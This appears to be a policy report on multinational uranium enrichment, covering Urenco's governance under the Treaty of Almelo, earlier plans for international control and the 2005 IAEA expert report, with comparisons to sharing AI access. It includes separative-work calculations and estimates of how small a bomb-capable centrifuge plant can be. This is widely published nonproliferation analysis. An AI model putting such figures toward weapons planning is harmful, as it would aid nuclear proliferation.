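# Multinational Uranium Enrichment and Urenco as Models for Sharing AI

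## Why uranium enrichment is shared, and the question this raises for AI

Multinational uranium enrichment is an arrangement in which several countries own, govern or draw fuel from one enrichment plant, so that each doesn't have to build its own. Enrichment raises the proportion of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium. Most nuclear power stations need enriched uranium, and the machines that produce it can also produce the explosive material for a bomb. Since 1946, governments have looked for ways to share the fuel more widely than the machines. The best-known result is Urenco, a company whose British, Dutch and German founders shared the technology among themselves and jointly controlled who else could have it. Two other ventures, Eurodif in France and a centre at Angarsk in Siberia, gave foreign partners shares and fuel but no technology.

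People who work on AI governance are interested in this record because advanced AI poses a similar problem. Many states want to use it, few can build it, and those few have reasons not to share the means of building it.

Cost is another reason to share enrichment. An enrichment plant is so expensive to build that it pays only if it serves a large fleet of reactors or sells abroad, according to *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), an expert group's report for the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate. As a result, the industry still has few operators. Russia's Rosatom, Urenco, China's CNNC and France's Orano together had more than 99% of world capacity in 2022, according to *Uranium Enrichment*, a guide from the World Nuclear Association, a trade body.

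### How a centrifuge plant works

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope whose atoms split readily in a reactor. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5% uranium-235, and weapons need about 90%. The IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms defines enriched uranium below 20% as low-enriched uranium (LEU) and uranium at or above 20% as highly enriched uranium (HEU).

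The two isotopes behave alike chemically, so enrichers separate them by weight, which differs by a little over 1%. They first turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feed it into a gas centrifuge, a tall, thin cylinder that spins in a vacuum at 50,000 to 70,000 revolutions a minute. The heavier molecules collect near the wall and the lighter ones stay nearer the middle. A temperature difference along the cylinder makes the gas circulate slowly, so the operator can draw off slightly enriched gas at one end and slightly depleted gas at the other.

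One pass through a single centrifuge enriches uranium very little, so operators link many centrifuges into a cascade. The enriched gas from each stage moves up to the next, and the depleted gas goes back down to be processed again. The product leaves at the top, and the waste, called tails, leaves at the bottom with a little uranium-235 still in it. Companies enlarge a plant by adding more of the same equipment. In World Nuclear News' *Urenco expansion plans to fuel nuclear growth* (2026), Laurent Odeh, Urenco's chief commercial officer, described the method as replicating modules that look exactly like the previous one.

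The same machines that enrich uranium to 5% for reactor fuel can enrich it further for bombs. An operator can do this by feeding reactor-grade gas back in or by re-piping the cascades so that the gas passes through more stages.

### How much of the work is already in the fuel

The yardstick for enrichment is the separative work unit, or SWU. It goes back to the physicist Paul Dirac, who in 1941 proposed giving every batch of uranium a "value", as Barzashka and Oelrich, in *Separation Theory*, explain. The value is the batch's mass times a function of its concentration x of uranium-235:

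V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x))

The function is zero for a half-and-half mixture and climbs as the uranium gets purer in either direction. Separative work is then the value of what comes out, product and tails together, minus the value of what went in. If a plant takes in F kilograms of feed at concentration f and turns out P kilograms of product at p and W kilograms of tails at w:

SWU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f)

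No uranium is lost during enrichment, so F = P + W and F·f = P·p + W·w. These two equations determine the feed and the tails once the three concentrations are known. Separative work tracks cost. MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001), a class handout, points out that separative work is proportional to the gas flowing through an ideal cascade, and so to the energy and capital required.

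Producing 1 kg of uranium enriched to 93%, a typical weapons figure, takes about 200 SWU if the plant starts from natural uranium (0.711%) and leaves 0.3% in its tails. Under the balance equations, the plant uses 225.5 kg of feed and leaves 224.5 kg of tails. With V(0.93) = 2.225, V(0.003) = 5.771 and V(0.00711) = 4.869, the separative work is 2.2 + 1,295.9 − 1,098.2 SWU.

Now start from reactor fuel at 4%. The plant needs only 25.1 kg of feed, V(0.04) is 2.924, and the sum is 2.2 + 138.8 − 73.3, or about 68 SWU. The other 132 SWU went into making the fuel. The same calculation for other starting points gives this:

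| Starting material | Feed for 1 kg at 93% | Work still to do | Share of work already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.711% | 225.5 kg | 200 SWU | 0% |
| 2% | 54.5 kg | 107 SWU | 46% |
| 4% | 25.1 kg | 68 SWU | 66% |
| 5% | 19.7 kg | 58 SWU | 71% |
| 20% | 4.7 kg | 20 SWU | 90% |

The second column explains the fourth, because most of the effort goes into removing a large mass of uranium-238 at the start. By the time the batch reaches 4% uranium-235, nearly nine-tenths of that mass is gone.

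Making reactor fuel takes about two thirds of the work of making bomb material. A store of fuel therefore gives a state with an enrichment plant a long head start, but a state without one has no way to do the remaining third and cannot make a weapon from uranium at 4%. The whole case for supplying fuel while withholding centrifuges depends on this difference.

Fueling a reactor also takes far more enrichment than making a bomb. A large reactor needs about 140,000 SWU a year, according to the World Nuclear Association. Barzashka and Oelrich calculate that enough HEU for one bomb takes about 5,360 SWU, using the IAEA's figure of 25 kg of uranium-235. They also calculate that a plant just big enough to fuel one reactor could instead make material for about 20 bombs a year from natural uranium, or 52 if it started from reactor-grade LEU.

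Commercial plants are far larger than that. In August 2026 Urenco began building an extension in New Mexico with 24 cascades and a capacity of 2.1 million SWU a year, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Plans to expand the enrichment capacity* (2026). Each cascade would provide 87,500 SWU a year, enough to produce a little over half of a reactor's yearly fuel or the uranium for about 16 bombs.

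An enrichment plant too small to be useful to the electricity industry can still be large enough for weapons. European centrifuges each deliver 40 to 100 SWU a year, so between 54 and 134 of them could make one bomb's worth of enriched uranium in a year. They would draw about 30 kilowatts, roughly as much as a dozen electric kettles. Gaseous diffusion, the older method that centrifuges replaced, would have needed about fifty times as much power. The IAEA's experts judged that the machines for one bomb's worth would fit in a good-sized conference room.

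### The treaty bargain and the counting of material

The governing rules come from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China). These five promise not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons, and to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members promise not to acquire them.

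Two articles in UNODA's text of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* matter most for enrichment. Article III requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material, and forbids any member to supply such a state with nuclear material or specialised equipment unless safeguards apply. In return, Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes without discrimination, and commits all members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information.

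Article IV does not mention enrichment. The IAEA's experts read the text and its negotiating history as leaving each state in good standing free to choose its own fuel cycle, including enrichment. They thought that allowing only multinational plants to enrich uranium would change the treaty's bargain, and they doubted that states without nuclear weapons would agree to this unless the nuclear-weapon states took further steps to disarm and accepted the same rule. Many states without nuclear weapons already felt that export restrictions denied them benefits they were due. Shared enrichment has therefore had to attract states to join voluntarily.

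Safeguards are mostly bookkeeping. The goal of the IAEA's model agreement is timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material. It treats material accountancy as fundamental, with seals and cameras in support. The operator divides a plant into zones and keeps a ledger for each, starting with the opening stock, adding what arrived and subtracting what left. Inspectors compare the ledger with what they find and measure themselves. Any gap is called "material unaccounted for". No measurement is perfect, so the gap is rarely zero, and inspectors have to judge whether measurement error alone could explain it.

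How urgently they need to know depends on the material. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else prepared could turn HEU metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days. For LEU the estimate is 3 to 12 months, because the state would have to enrich it first.

At a plant that handles tonnes of nuclear material, a small percentage error in counting it can hide enough material for a bomb. An error of 1% on a tonne of plutonium is 10 kg, and the IAEA treats 8 kg as a significant quantity. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* revisits Miller's argument that the agency could not meet its own detection goals at large plutonium plants.

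Secrecy also makes centrifuge halls difficult to inspect. Owners do not want outsiders studying their machines, and inspectorates would rather their staff did not learn how to build them. Inspectors therefore rely heavily on indirect evidence, such as the enrichment level of the uranium in the pipes and stray particles on surfaces, and supplement it with short-notice visits to the cascades.

Safeguards offer only detection. Article X lets a member leave the treaty on three months' notice if it judges that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. The IAEA's experts worried about "breakout", in which a host state expels the foreign staff, quits the treaty and runs the plant for itself. They thought an established plant might then produce enough HEU for a bomb in as little as a few months.

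### Two assurances that pull apart

The same experts, whom the agency's director general Mohamed ElBaradei had appointed in 2004, said that two aims dominate every judgement about shared nuclear plants. The first is assurance of non-proliferation, which means confidence that an arrangement will not help anyone towards a bomb. The second is assurance of supply, a credible promise that a state without its own plant will still get fuel, even during a political dispute. They said that either aim is hard to achieve fully, and that achieving both is harder still.

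Their tables of pros and cons show why. One option they considered was a guarantee from existing suppliers to any state that gave up enrichment. It scored well on non-proliferation because no know-how would spread, but badly on supply because the customer would depend entirely on the consent of the supplier governments. Both scores reflect the suppliers' control over the fuel. Customers know that a supplier that can refuse fuel to a state it suspects of building a bomb can also refuse it over a trade dispute.

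States can want an enrichment plant for reasons other than weapons. The experts listed bad experiences with suppliers, a shortage of foreign currency, national prestige, hopes of industrial spin-offs and the chance of a commercial edge. Nikitin (2012), in *Managing the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, a report for the US Congress, notes that most proposals to discourage new enrichment plants have focused on guaranteeing fuel, because fuel security is a major justification for building them. A guarantee addresses worries about supply, but it does much less to satisfy a desire for prestige or industrial growth, and nothing to satisfy a government that wants nuclear weapons. The experts conceded that even a very lucrative offer might not dissuade a country determined to acquire them.

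### The same question for AI

A developer trains an AI model by passing huge amounts of text, code and other data through a network and adjusting the billions of numbers inside it, called weights, until its outputs improve. Training a leading model takes large numbers of specialised chips and skills that few teams have. Running the finished model takes far less, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can do it. A developer can also keep the weights on its own computers and sell access to a hosted service, where customers send in questions or tasks and receive the results without holding the model. In this report, "AI benefits" means what a state gains from using such systems, and "AI capability" means the ability to build advanced ones or to run them without anyone else's permission.

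Can a state be given the use of advanced AI without the ability to make it? A hosted service looks much like a fuel delivery, and both of the experts' assurances apply to it. The supplier wants confidence that access won't help the customer learn to make advanced AI itself, and the customer wants confidence that access will continue. The IAEA's group described two levels between full access to enrichment technology and none: knowing how to assemble and maintain the machines, and knowing how to operate them. A state that held a model's weights but could not train a successor would fall somewhere in that range.

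The comparison is imperfect in at least three ways. First, a customer can use a model's outputs to train another model, a practice called distillation, whereas reactor fuel does not help its owner build a centrifuge. Second, uranium taken from a plant will be missing from the plant's accounts, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector would have to count something else, perhaps chips. Third, a supplier that turns hostile can shut off a hosted AI service the same day, while a reactor with fresh fuel in its core will run for a year or more.

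## Proposals to replace national enrichment plants, 1946 to 2005

### An international owner for everything dangerous

The first and most drastic plan for sharing enrichment became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. In January 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, a US government committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department asked five consultants how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, the head of a public power authority, chaired the group. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer did most to shape its answer, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb programme.

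Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own and run every activity that could lead to a bomb, including uranium mining, enrichment, plutonium production and research on atomic explosives. Countries could keep radioactive tracers, small research reactors and some power reactors, under licence and light inspection. Even those power reactors would run on material that only the Authority could make. Barnard and colleagues expected the Authority's own plants to produce about half of all nuclear electricity.

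The consultants gave two reasons for going so far beyond inspection. First, if only the Authority could lawfully enrich uranium, any national plant would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out what its uranium was for. Second, an agency that only policed others would soon know too little to recognise a new route to the bomb. The American enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were enormous and used vast amounts of power, but the consultants noted that no law of nature required this. Centrifuges later made smaller, more efficient plants possible.

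The Authority would therefore have to know the technology at least as well as any government. Acheson's committee outlined how the United States could hand over its secrets in stages. Other governments would first receive enough information to judge the plan. The Authority would get most of the remaining science when it was set up, industrial know-how when it was ready to build plants, and bomb design last. The committee estimated that the first release might shorten a capable country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year. It set no date for the United States to stop making bombs.

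Bernard Baruch, an adviser to several presidents, took a revised plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) called for the Authority to have "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities and to spread its plants around the world. Baruch put more emphasis on punishment than the consultants had. He warned that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret. He argued that this left no time for a long debate, so no great power should be able to veto the penalty. Under the plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the control system was working.

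The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. According to an American diplomatic telegram (Smith, 1946), he wanted an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones. This would have required the United States to disarm without the control system it wanted, while the American plan would have required the Soviet Union to accept foreign control when the United States still had bombs.

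A better sequence might not have saved the talks. According to the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. Most of the documents come from Stalin's own files and concern the last three months of 1946 (Holloway 2020, *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*). The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in 1949.

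### Eisenhower's bank

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, President Eisenhower asked much less of governments. They would contribute some of their uranium and fissile material to an international bank, and a new agency would store it and distribute it for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation. Governments would keep their enrichment plants and the secrets of how they worked.

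The speech led to the creation of the IAEA in 1957, but the agency did not become the bank Eisenhower had described, because suppliers mostly dealt with their customers directly. The idea partly survived in the 1960s, when the United States several times transferred legal ownership of research-reactor fuel to the IAEA, which then transferred ownership to the recipient without ever physically controlling the fuel. Atoms for Peace spread civilian nuclear knowledge widely, which increased the fear that someone would use it for weapons.

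### The studies of the 1970s

Two events revived the idea of shared plants. In May 1974 India carried out what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion, and the oil crisis led governments to plan many more reactors. The main worry was reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel. Reprocessing used fairly conventional industrial methods, while enrichment was still hard and secret.

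From 1975 to 1977 the IAEA studied regional fuel-cycle centres. Only five countries outside the centrally planned economies were then producing more than 50 tonnes of used fuel a year, and the agency expected about 25 to do so by 1990. If each built its own reprocessing plant, many more countries would be able to separate plutonium. The study suggested that groups of countries could jointly own, and perhaps manage, a centre under a body of government representatives. A country could also open an existing national plant to partners.

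They judged the idea technically sound but did not settle who would learn the technology. The later expert group listed technology transfer among the unsolved problems, along with physical protection and the risk that the host country would obstruct its partners. Enrichment was only a possible addition to the centres.

The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, a broader study that ran from 1977 to 1980, concluded that no fuel cycle was inherently safer than the others and that technical fixes could not make up for weak political arrangements. Its participants thought multinational ownership might help limit the number of enrichment plants, but warned that such plants would be more complicated to manage. They also discussed an International Nuclear Fuel Authority, but saw little demand for its services.

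Much of their discussion was about suppliers that had applied new non-proliferation conditions to contracts already signed, and had delayed deliveries or threatened to while they negotiated. Actual interruptions had been few. They had delayed customers and cost them money, but hadn't damaged electricity production. Customers still worried that they couldn't plan around a supplier whose terms might change.

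The participants considered two remedies. Electricity companies or governments could pledge part of their fuel stocks to a common pool, or an international bank could hold a reserve. Either way, existing owners would keep the enrichment plants and their secrets. The participants wanted fuel to flow automatically once a case met criteria agreed in advance, with few or no further approvals from supplier governments. They also recognised that governments were unlikely to give up the power to intervene. This made any remedy that depended on suppliers waiving their approval unlikely to succeed.

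An IAEA committee tried from 1980 to 1987 to agree on principles of supply, and failed. The expert group of 2005 concluded that all these efforts collapsed mainly because governments could not agree which non-proliferation commitments should entitle a country to take part. The urgency also faded as reactor building slowed in much of the developed world. Participants at an IAEA symposium in 1997 had given another reason, that governments wanted political legitimacy and public support while the industry wanted plants that worked and made money. The symposium also helped widen the discussion from reprocessing to include enrichment.

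### ElBaradei's call in 2003

In October 2003, ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, revived the goal of replacing national plants. His article in *The Economist* proposed limiting enrichment and reprocessing "exclusively to facilities under multinational control" while assuring legitimate users a supply of fuel. The rule would have covered every country, including those that already had plants. ElBaradei was open to different forms of ownership, but wanted the new arrangements to limit the spread of sensitive information.

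By then, inspectors had found undeclared nuclear work in several countries, smugglers were selling enrichment technology, and North Korea had announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The plan still met familiar resistance. According to the International Peace Institute's *Nuclear Energy, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament*, many states did not want to put the industry under multinational control, nuclear companies had their own interests, and sceptics doubted that any arrangement would treat all countries alike for long.

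The debate narrowed to how to assure supply for countries that buy their nuclear fuel. By 2009 there were eleven proposals for doing this, and most of the governments behind them had fuel industries of their own.

### The expert report of 2005

The report of ElBaradei's expert group (INFCIRC/640) is still the fullest survey of the options. Bruno Pellaud, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, chaired the group. Its members came from supplier countries such as France, Russia and the United States, and also from Iran, India, Pakistan, Israel and Brazil. They served as individuals and did not all agree that shared plants were desirable or feasible. They compared each option with a national plant under ordinary safeguards and listed its advantages and drawbacks, without ranking the options systematically.

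The IAEA's experts sorted the options into three types.

| Type | Who owns the plant | Main attraction | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Supply guarantee | Its existing owner | No know-how spreads, and nobody has to build a plant | Customers still depend on the consent of supplier governments |
| II. Converted national plant | A new international entity | No new plant, and possibly safeguards where there were none | Customers would want several such plants, in politically different countries |
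| III. New joint plant | The partners | Partners watch one another and share costs | More people may learn the technology |

Type I has three grades. Enrichment companies could promise to stand in for one another, a group of governments could back that promise, or the IAEA could guarantee supply itself. The IAEA would have the widest authority, but its Board of Governors would have to approve any guarantee, so a customer would have to deal with 35 governments instead of one or a few. The customer would give up building its own enrichment plant for at least the length of the supply contract. The experts did not settle how much research it could continue during that time.

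They thought Eurodif was the most likely model for Type II. The new entity would have to compete in an existing market while also having to guarantee supply. Type III would also need to justify its cost, since the world already had enough enrichment capacity.

### Five risks and two scales

The group judged the security of each arrangement by five risks, and different features of a plant drive them:

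- **Diversion** means secretly taking material from the plant. A multinational staff makes this harder, unless its members collude.
- **Theft** by outsiders depends on guards and barriers. One well-protected plant is easier to secure than many scattered ones.
- **Spread of technology** depends mostly on how much the partners may learn.
- **A secret parallel programme** is easier to hide behind a declared plant, which provides trained staff, a reason to buy equipment and an innocent explanation for traces of enriched uranium.
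- **Breakout** means that the host seizes the plant. Like a parallel programme, it is mainly a worry when the host did not already have the technology.

Foreign staff and partners would give some protection against breakout, because expelling them would alert other states. The experts also suggested that host countries could give up their right to leave the treaty, or agree that if they left, safeguards would continue and they would return equipment. A government willing to seize a plant might break those promises too, so much would depend on how other states responded.

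Two scales describe what a partner gets. The first measures access to technology, from none, to knowing how to operate the machines, to knowing how to assemble and maintain them, to full access. The second measures involvement, from a simple supply contract, to shared ownership, to a part in management, to a part in operating the plant, to joint research, design and construction.

A country can rank high on one scale and low on the other. Eurodif's foreign partners had ownership but no access, whereas Urenco's founders had full access and, at first, did joint research. A partner can also help to set prices and approve budgets without learning how a centrifuge works. The scales are harder to separate when a partner helps to operate the plant, because its staff learn how to run it.

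Reducing one of these risks can increase another. Foreign staff make diversion harder because they are close enough to notice it, but that closeness can also teach them the technology. Full sharing is safest among countries that have already developed their own know-how, because they have little left to learn from one another. The experts thought the Urenco model suited such partners, and the Eurodif model suited groups in which most members had not developed their own.

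They ended with five approaches, to be introduced gradually:

1. Strengthen the existing market through long-term contracts and open supplier arrangements with government backing.
2. Create international supply guarantees with the IAEA taking part, perhaps as the administrator of a fuel bank.
3. Encourage owners to convert existing plants to multinational ones voluntarily.
4. Build new joint plants, especially regional ones, through voluntary agreements on ownership, management or rights to the output.
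5. If nuclear power expands greatly, develop a fuel cycle with stronger multilateral arrangements by region or continent.

### The objection from states without plants

Many states without nuclear weapons see such schemes as a threat to their rights under Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They fear that a voluntary promise not to enrich will become the normal condition for buying fuel, and later an obligation. They also object that if newcomers give up enrichment and existing suppliers do not, the suppliers keep both the technology and the customers. According to the International Peace Institute, critics told the IAEA's board and treaty meetings that the proposals came out of suppliers' concerns and might never lead to a truly shared fuel cycle. In November 2009 the board approved a fuel reserve in Russia, but eight members voted against it and three abstained.

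Supporters reply that no country has to join, and the expert group recommended voluntary arrangements. The group thought some countries would need incentives outside the nuclear field, such as trade benefits, security guarantees or help with other forms of energy.

Supporters can also note that the market already serves most buyers well. Over two years, one Finnish power station bought uranium from mines in seven countries and enrichment from three companies. The International Peace Institute found that suppliers rarely withheld fuel for political reasons.

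The market argument is sound for a country like Finland but weaker for a government that expects to quarrel with the main suppliers, and the experts acknowledged that the market might not reassure everyone. The argument also weakens the case for guarantees, because if suppliers rarely cut anyone off, most customers gain little from a guarantee and have little reason to give up a right in exchange for one.

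The reply that participation is voluntary is stronger, but it does not remove the inequality. ElBaradei's proposal would have put the suppliers' plants under multinational control. The supply guarantees that replaced it in the debate would not have changed control of those plants, and under the stricter versions only the customers would have had to give something up.

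## How the Treaty of Almelo and its Joint Committee run Urenco

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands merged their work on gas centrifuges under the Treaty of Almelo. Ministers signed it in the Dutch town of Almelo on 4 March 1970, and it came into force on 19 July 1971. Urenco still operates under it. The treaty began as a business arrangement between three governments that wanted to enrich uranium themselves, unlike the plans of 1946 and 2003, which aimed to take enrichment away from national governments.

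### Why three governments pooled their centrifuges

All three countries had centrifuge programmes before they signed the treaty. Around 1960, experts at the US Atomic Energy Commission judged West Germany's programme the most extensive and complete in the world, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents. In 1964 the German government set up a company at Jülich to develop a centrifuge for industrial use, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*.

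The three countries merged their programmes mainly for commercial reasons. The IAEA's 2005 expert group explained that each country could have secured its own supply by enriching uranium for its reactors, but not at a competitive price. By sharing the costs, the three could serve their home markets first and then, if the product was cheap enough, sell it abroad.

The treaty's preamble has the same emphasis. It refers to the rapid growth of nuclear power in Europe, the need for a large European enrichment capacity and the benefits of technological cooperation. Its last clause adds the condition that any cooperation must fit the three governments' policies and international obligations on non-proliferation.

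Britain also had diplomatic motives. *Spinning into Europe* (2002), a history based on official documents, shows that Harold Wilson's government used advanced technology to support its attempt to join the Common Market. The government hoped that limiting the partnership to West Germany and the Netherlands would weaken France's leading role in Europe and Franco-German ties. It was willing to accept serious friction with the United States to get a European source of enriched uranium.

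Because an enrichment plant on German soil was politically sensitive at the time, the partners put the first German-owned capacity in the Netherlands. Dutch and German shareholders owned the plant jointly, and an international team ran it.

Some people worried that sharing the technology would help more countries build bombs. A British member of parliament raised this concern in February 1972, and the minister David Price replied that the treaty's rules on secrecy, safeguards and government supervision were meant to limit the risk. According to Hansard (1972), the record of parliamentary debates, Price added that international collaboration was "in itself a valuable assurance against misuse".

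### Equal partners and a committee of three

The UK Government's *Agreement on Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge* (1971) prints the treaty's seventeen articles and two annexes in full. Article I commits the three governments to collaborate on enriching uranium and manufacturing centrifuges. They do this through "joint industrial enterprises", which became Urenco. Each government, or a company it nominates, has the right to take part on equal terms.

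Article II creates the Joint Committee. Each government sends one representative, who may bring advisers and has one vote. Every decision has to be unanimous. The chair passes from country to country each year, and the governments split the administrative costs equally. The committee's main powers are these:

| Matter | What the Joint Committee does |
|---|---|
| Safeguards, classification and security | Decides any question that arises |
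| Centrifuge information leaving the three countries | Decides on each proposal |
| Licences to use the technology outside the three countries | Decides on each proposal |
| Exports of equipment or materials, including enriched uranium | Decides on each proposal |
| The founding documents and composition of the joint companies | Approves them, and decides whether any change may go ahead |
| Sites for major plants | Approves them |
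| Research that the governments jointly fund | Approves it |
| Collaboration agreements with other countries | Advises the governments, which have to conclude them jointly |

Each government can veto new owners because the Joint Committee has power over the companies' composition. Under Article II.7, the committee can also turn its decisions into directives at any time, and the companies must carry them out.

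The governments gave themselves closer financial control while the business was small. Until the companies had built the capacity for 350 tonnes of separative work a year (350,000 SWU, enough for two or three large reactors), the committee also had to approve any clause in a main contract that might have major financial implications. After that, this power lapsed, but the committee kept its political powers.

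Because the Joint Committee decides unanimously, any one government can block a new proposal, such as an export, by voting against it. But once the committee has approved an export, a government that changes its mind needs both partners' votes for a directive to stop it. It can still apply its own national laws, but only to exports from its own territory.

### What the partners share and what they give up

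Annex I sets out how the partners share their inventions. Each government promised to do all it could to get the joint companies a free licence for the centrifuge patents and know-how that it or its national bodies already held. A group with one member from each country would then assess how much each country's earlier work had contributed to the first joint plant design, and the companies would pay royalties accordingly. New inventions from the joint programme belong to the joint companies, which license them free of charge for work within the collaboration.

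In return, under Article III, no government may engage in or assist the commercial use of gas centrifuges for enrichment outside the partnership. A government that wants to start a new commercial research programme must first offer it to the joint companies. If the companies don't accept within four months, the government can go ahead alone, but it must offer them the results on fair terms and wait another four months before using the results.

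Article III also gives the founders an assurance of supply. The companies must make their best efforts to fill every order from customers in the three countries, even if that means building new capacity. If the home government or its industry covers any missing finance, the companies are bound to fill the order. Customers elsewhere have no such right under the treaty and depend on their contracts and the consent of the three governments.

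The word "commercial" leaves a gap in Article III. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) argues that the treaty gives Britain's partners no legal power to stop it from building a separate, non-commercial plant for military purposes. Article IV may narrow the gap, because a government may use information received from its partners only for the collaboration unless they agree otherwise. The gap took on practical importance in June 2026, when Britain asked Urenco for help with naval reactor fuel.

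### Secrets, safeguards and leaving

Article V and Annex II govern classified information. The three countries matched their secrecy grades, so a British "Secret" document becomes "Geheim" in Germany and the Netherlands. The receiving country may not lower the grade without the sending country's consent. Papers travel by diplomatic bag or an equally secure route. Before entering a restricted area, visitors need security clearance from their own country and written accreditation that specifies how long they may have access and up to what grade.

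If secrets leak, the country where the leak occurred must tell the country that supplied them, or the Joint Committee if the partners developed them together. Only the country where the leak occurred can investigate it and handle any prosecution. The other partners can submit relevant information and have a right to learn the outcome. Each partner therefore relies on the police and courts of the other two, which became important after A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge know-how in the Netherlands in the 1970s.

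Under Article VI, the governments promise that nothing from the collaboration will help any state without nuclear weapons acquire them. The definition of such a state explicitly includes members of the partnership, so the promise covers West Germany and the Netherlands as well as foreign customers. The governments also promise that the joint companies will not produce weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons. This promise applies to Urenco's British plant too, although Britain has nuclear weapons. It does not cover highly enriched fuel for submarines.

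Article VII also requires inspections. Inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency, check the material in Germany and the Netherlands, while Britain originally applied its own accounting system. Representatives of the three governments visit one another to confirm that the procedures work. Any obligations to the IAEA also apply, and exports to other countries must have equivalent safeguards.

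Disputes about the treaty go first to the Joint Committee and then to the governments. If the governments still disagree, one can ask for arbitration, but any other can block this on security grounds. The arbitrators decide by majority, and there is no appeal. They apply the treaty, which entitles each government to vote no, so arbitration offers little help to a government that has simply lost a vote on an export.

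Article XV lets a government leave after the treaty's first ten years, on one year's notice. Article XVII then requires the partners to arrange for the peaceful-use promises, the safeguards and the protection of secrets to continue. Articles V, VI and VII stay in force until the partners agree on these arrangements, but Article II, under which they vote on exports, does not. A government that left would still have to protect the secrets and use its uranium only for peaceful purposes, but it would no longer need its former partners' votes to export unless the exit negotiations produced a new commitment.

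### How a proposal gets approved

If an electricity company in Asia wants to buy enriched uranium from the plant at Almelo, Urenco's managers negotiate the price and delivery dates, and they can drop the deal if it isn't profitable. The Joint Committee considers whether the customer is suitable, and any of the three governments can block the sale. If all three agree, Urenco still needs permission from the Dutch authorities. The Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, in 2019 that exports outside the European Union always require both an export licence and a transport licence. The Netherlands can therefore refuse a shipment from Almelo at two stages, while Britain and Germany can refuse it at only one.

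Exporting the technology takes longer. On 1 June 1989, Urenco and its American partners signed a memorandum of understanding to build an enrichment plant in the United States. The memorandum didn't commit the companies to anything, but they needed to exchange some information to judge whether the project made sense. According to a paper for the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, the transfer took place in phases. For about nine months, while the companies negotiated the commercial terms, Urenco was to hand over only information at the lowest classification level. An exchange of letters between the US nuclear regulator and the Joint Committee was enough to protect that information.

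The next phase covered information up to the highest classification, so it required a treaty with the United States, which the four governments signed in July 1992. The resulting plant, in New Mexico, began operating in 2010.

Because of the phases, Urenco would have given away only the least sensitive information if the commercial talks had failed in the first nine months. The companies could have stopped the project by withdrawing because it was unprofitable, any of the three European governments by voting against it, and the United States by refusing the conditions. The IAEA's experts noted that the governments' agreement did not cover the project's commercial viability, which was entirely a matter for Urenco's managers and shareholders.

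### The company and its two sets of supervisors

Urenco had a capacity of 17.2 million SWU a year at the end of 2025, according to its *Annual report and accounts 2025*. That is about 49 times the initial capacity in the treaty, and enough for roughly 120 large reactors. The company has plants at Capenhurst in England, Almelo in the Netherlands, Gronau in Germany and Eunice in New Mexico. It employs more than 2,700 people and serves over 50 customers in more than 20 countries. Its revenue in 2025 was €2.1 billion, and it had orders worth €21.3 billion, some for delivery in the 2040s.

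The strong demand behind these orders is recent. Laurent Odeh, Urenco's chief commercial officer, told World Nuclear News that in 2020 the company expected to be smaller by 2030, because the world had too much enrichment capacity and prices were low. It now plans to add 4.6 million SWU in the United States, the Netherlands and Germany over about six years. It also plans to enrich uranium to as much as 19.75% at Capenhurst from 2031, for new types of reactor. That is just under the 20% threshold for highly enriched uranium.

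The British and Dutch governments each own a third of Urenco through holding companies. Two German electricity companies, RWE and E.ON, share the remaining third equally. The German government reportedly wants to buy them out for €4 billion, according to Nieuws.nl's *Duitsland wil belang in uraniumverrijker Urenco kopen* (2026).

The owners act through the board of directors, which sets the strategy and approves large investments. In May 2025, when Urenco published its *Base Listing Particulars* (2025), a document for bond investors, the board had nine members: an independent chair, the chief executive, the finance chief and two directors from each of the three shareholder groups. In the document, Urenco warns investors that its interests and those of a shareholder will not always coincide.

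The Joint Committee is separate from Urenco's board. According to Urenco's *Governance* page, the committee has no role in day-to-day operations, though the company's executives meet it periodically. Hibbs and Rengifo (2013), in *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?*, explain that the board runs the business but needs the committee's approval for plans involving matters that the treaty assigns to the committee, such as a sale of shares.

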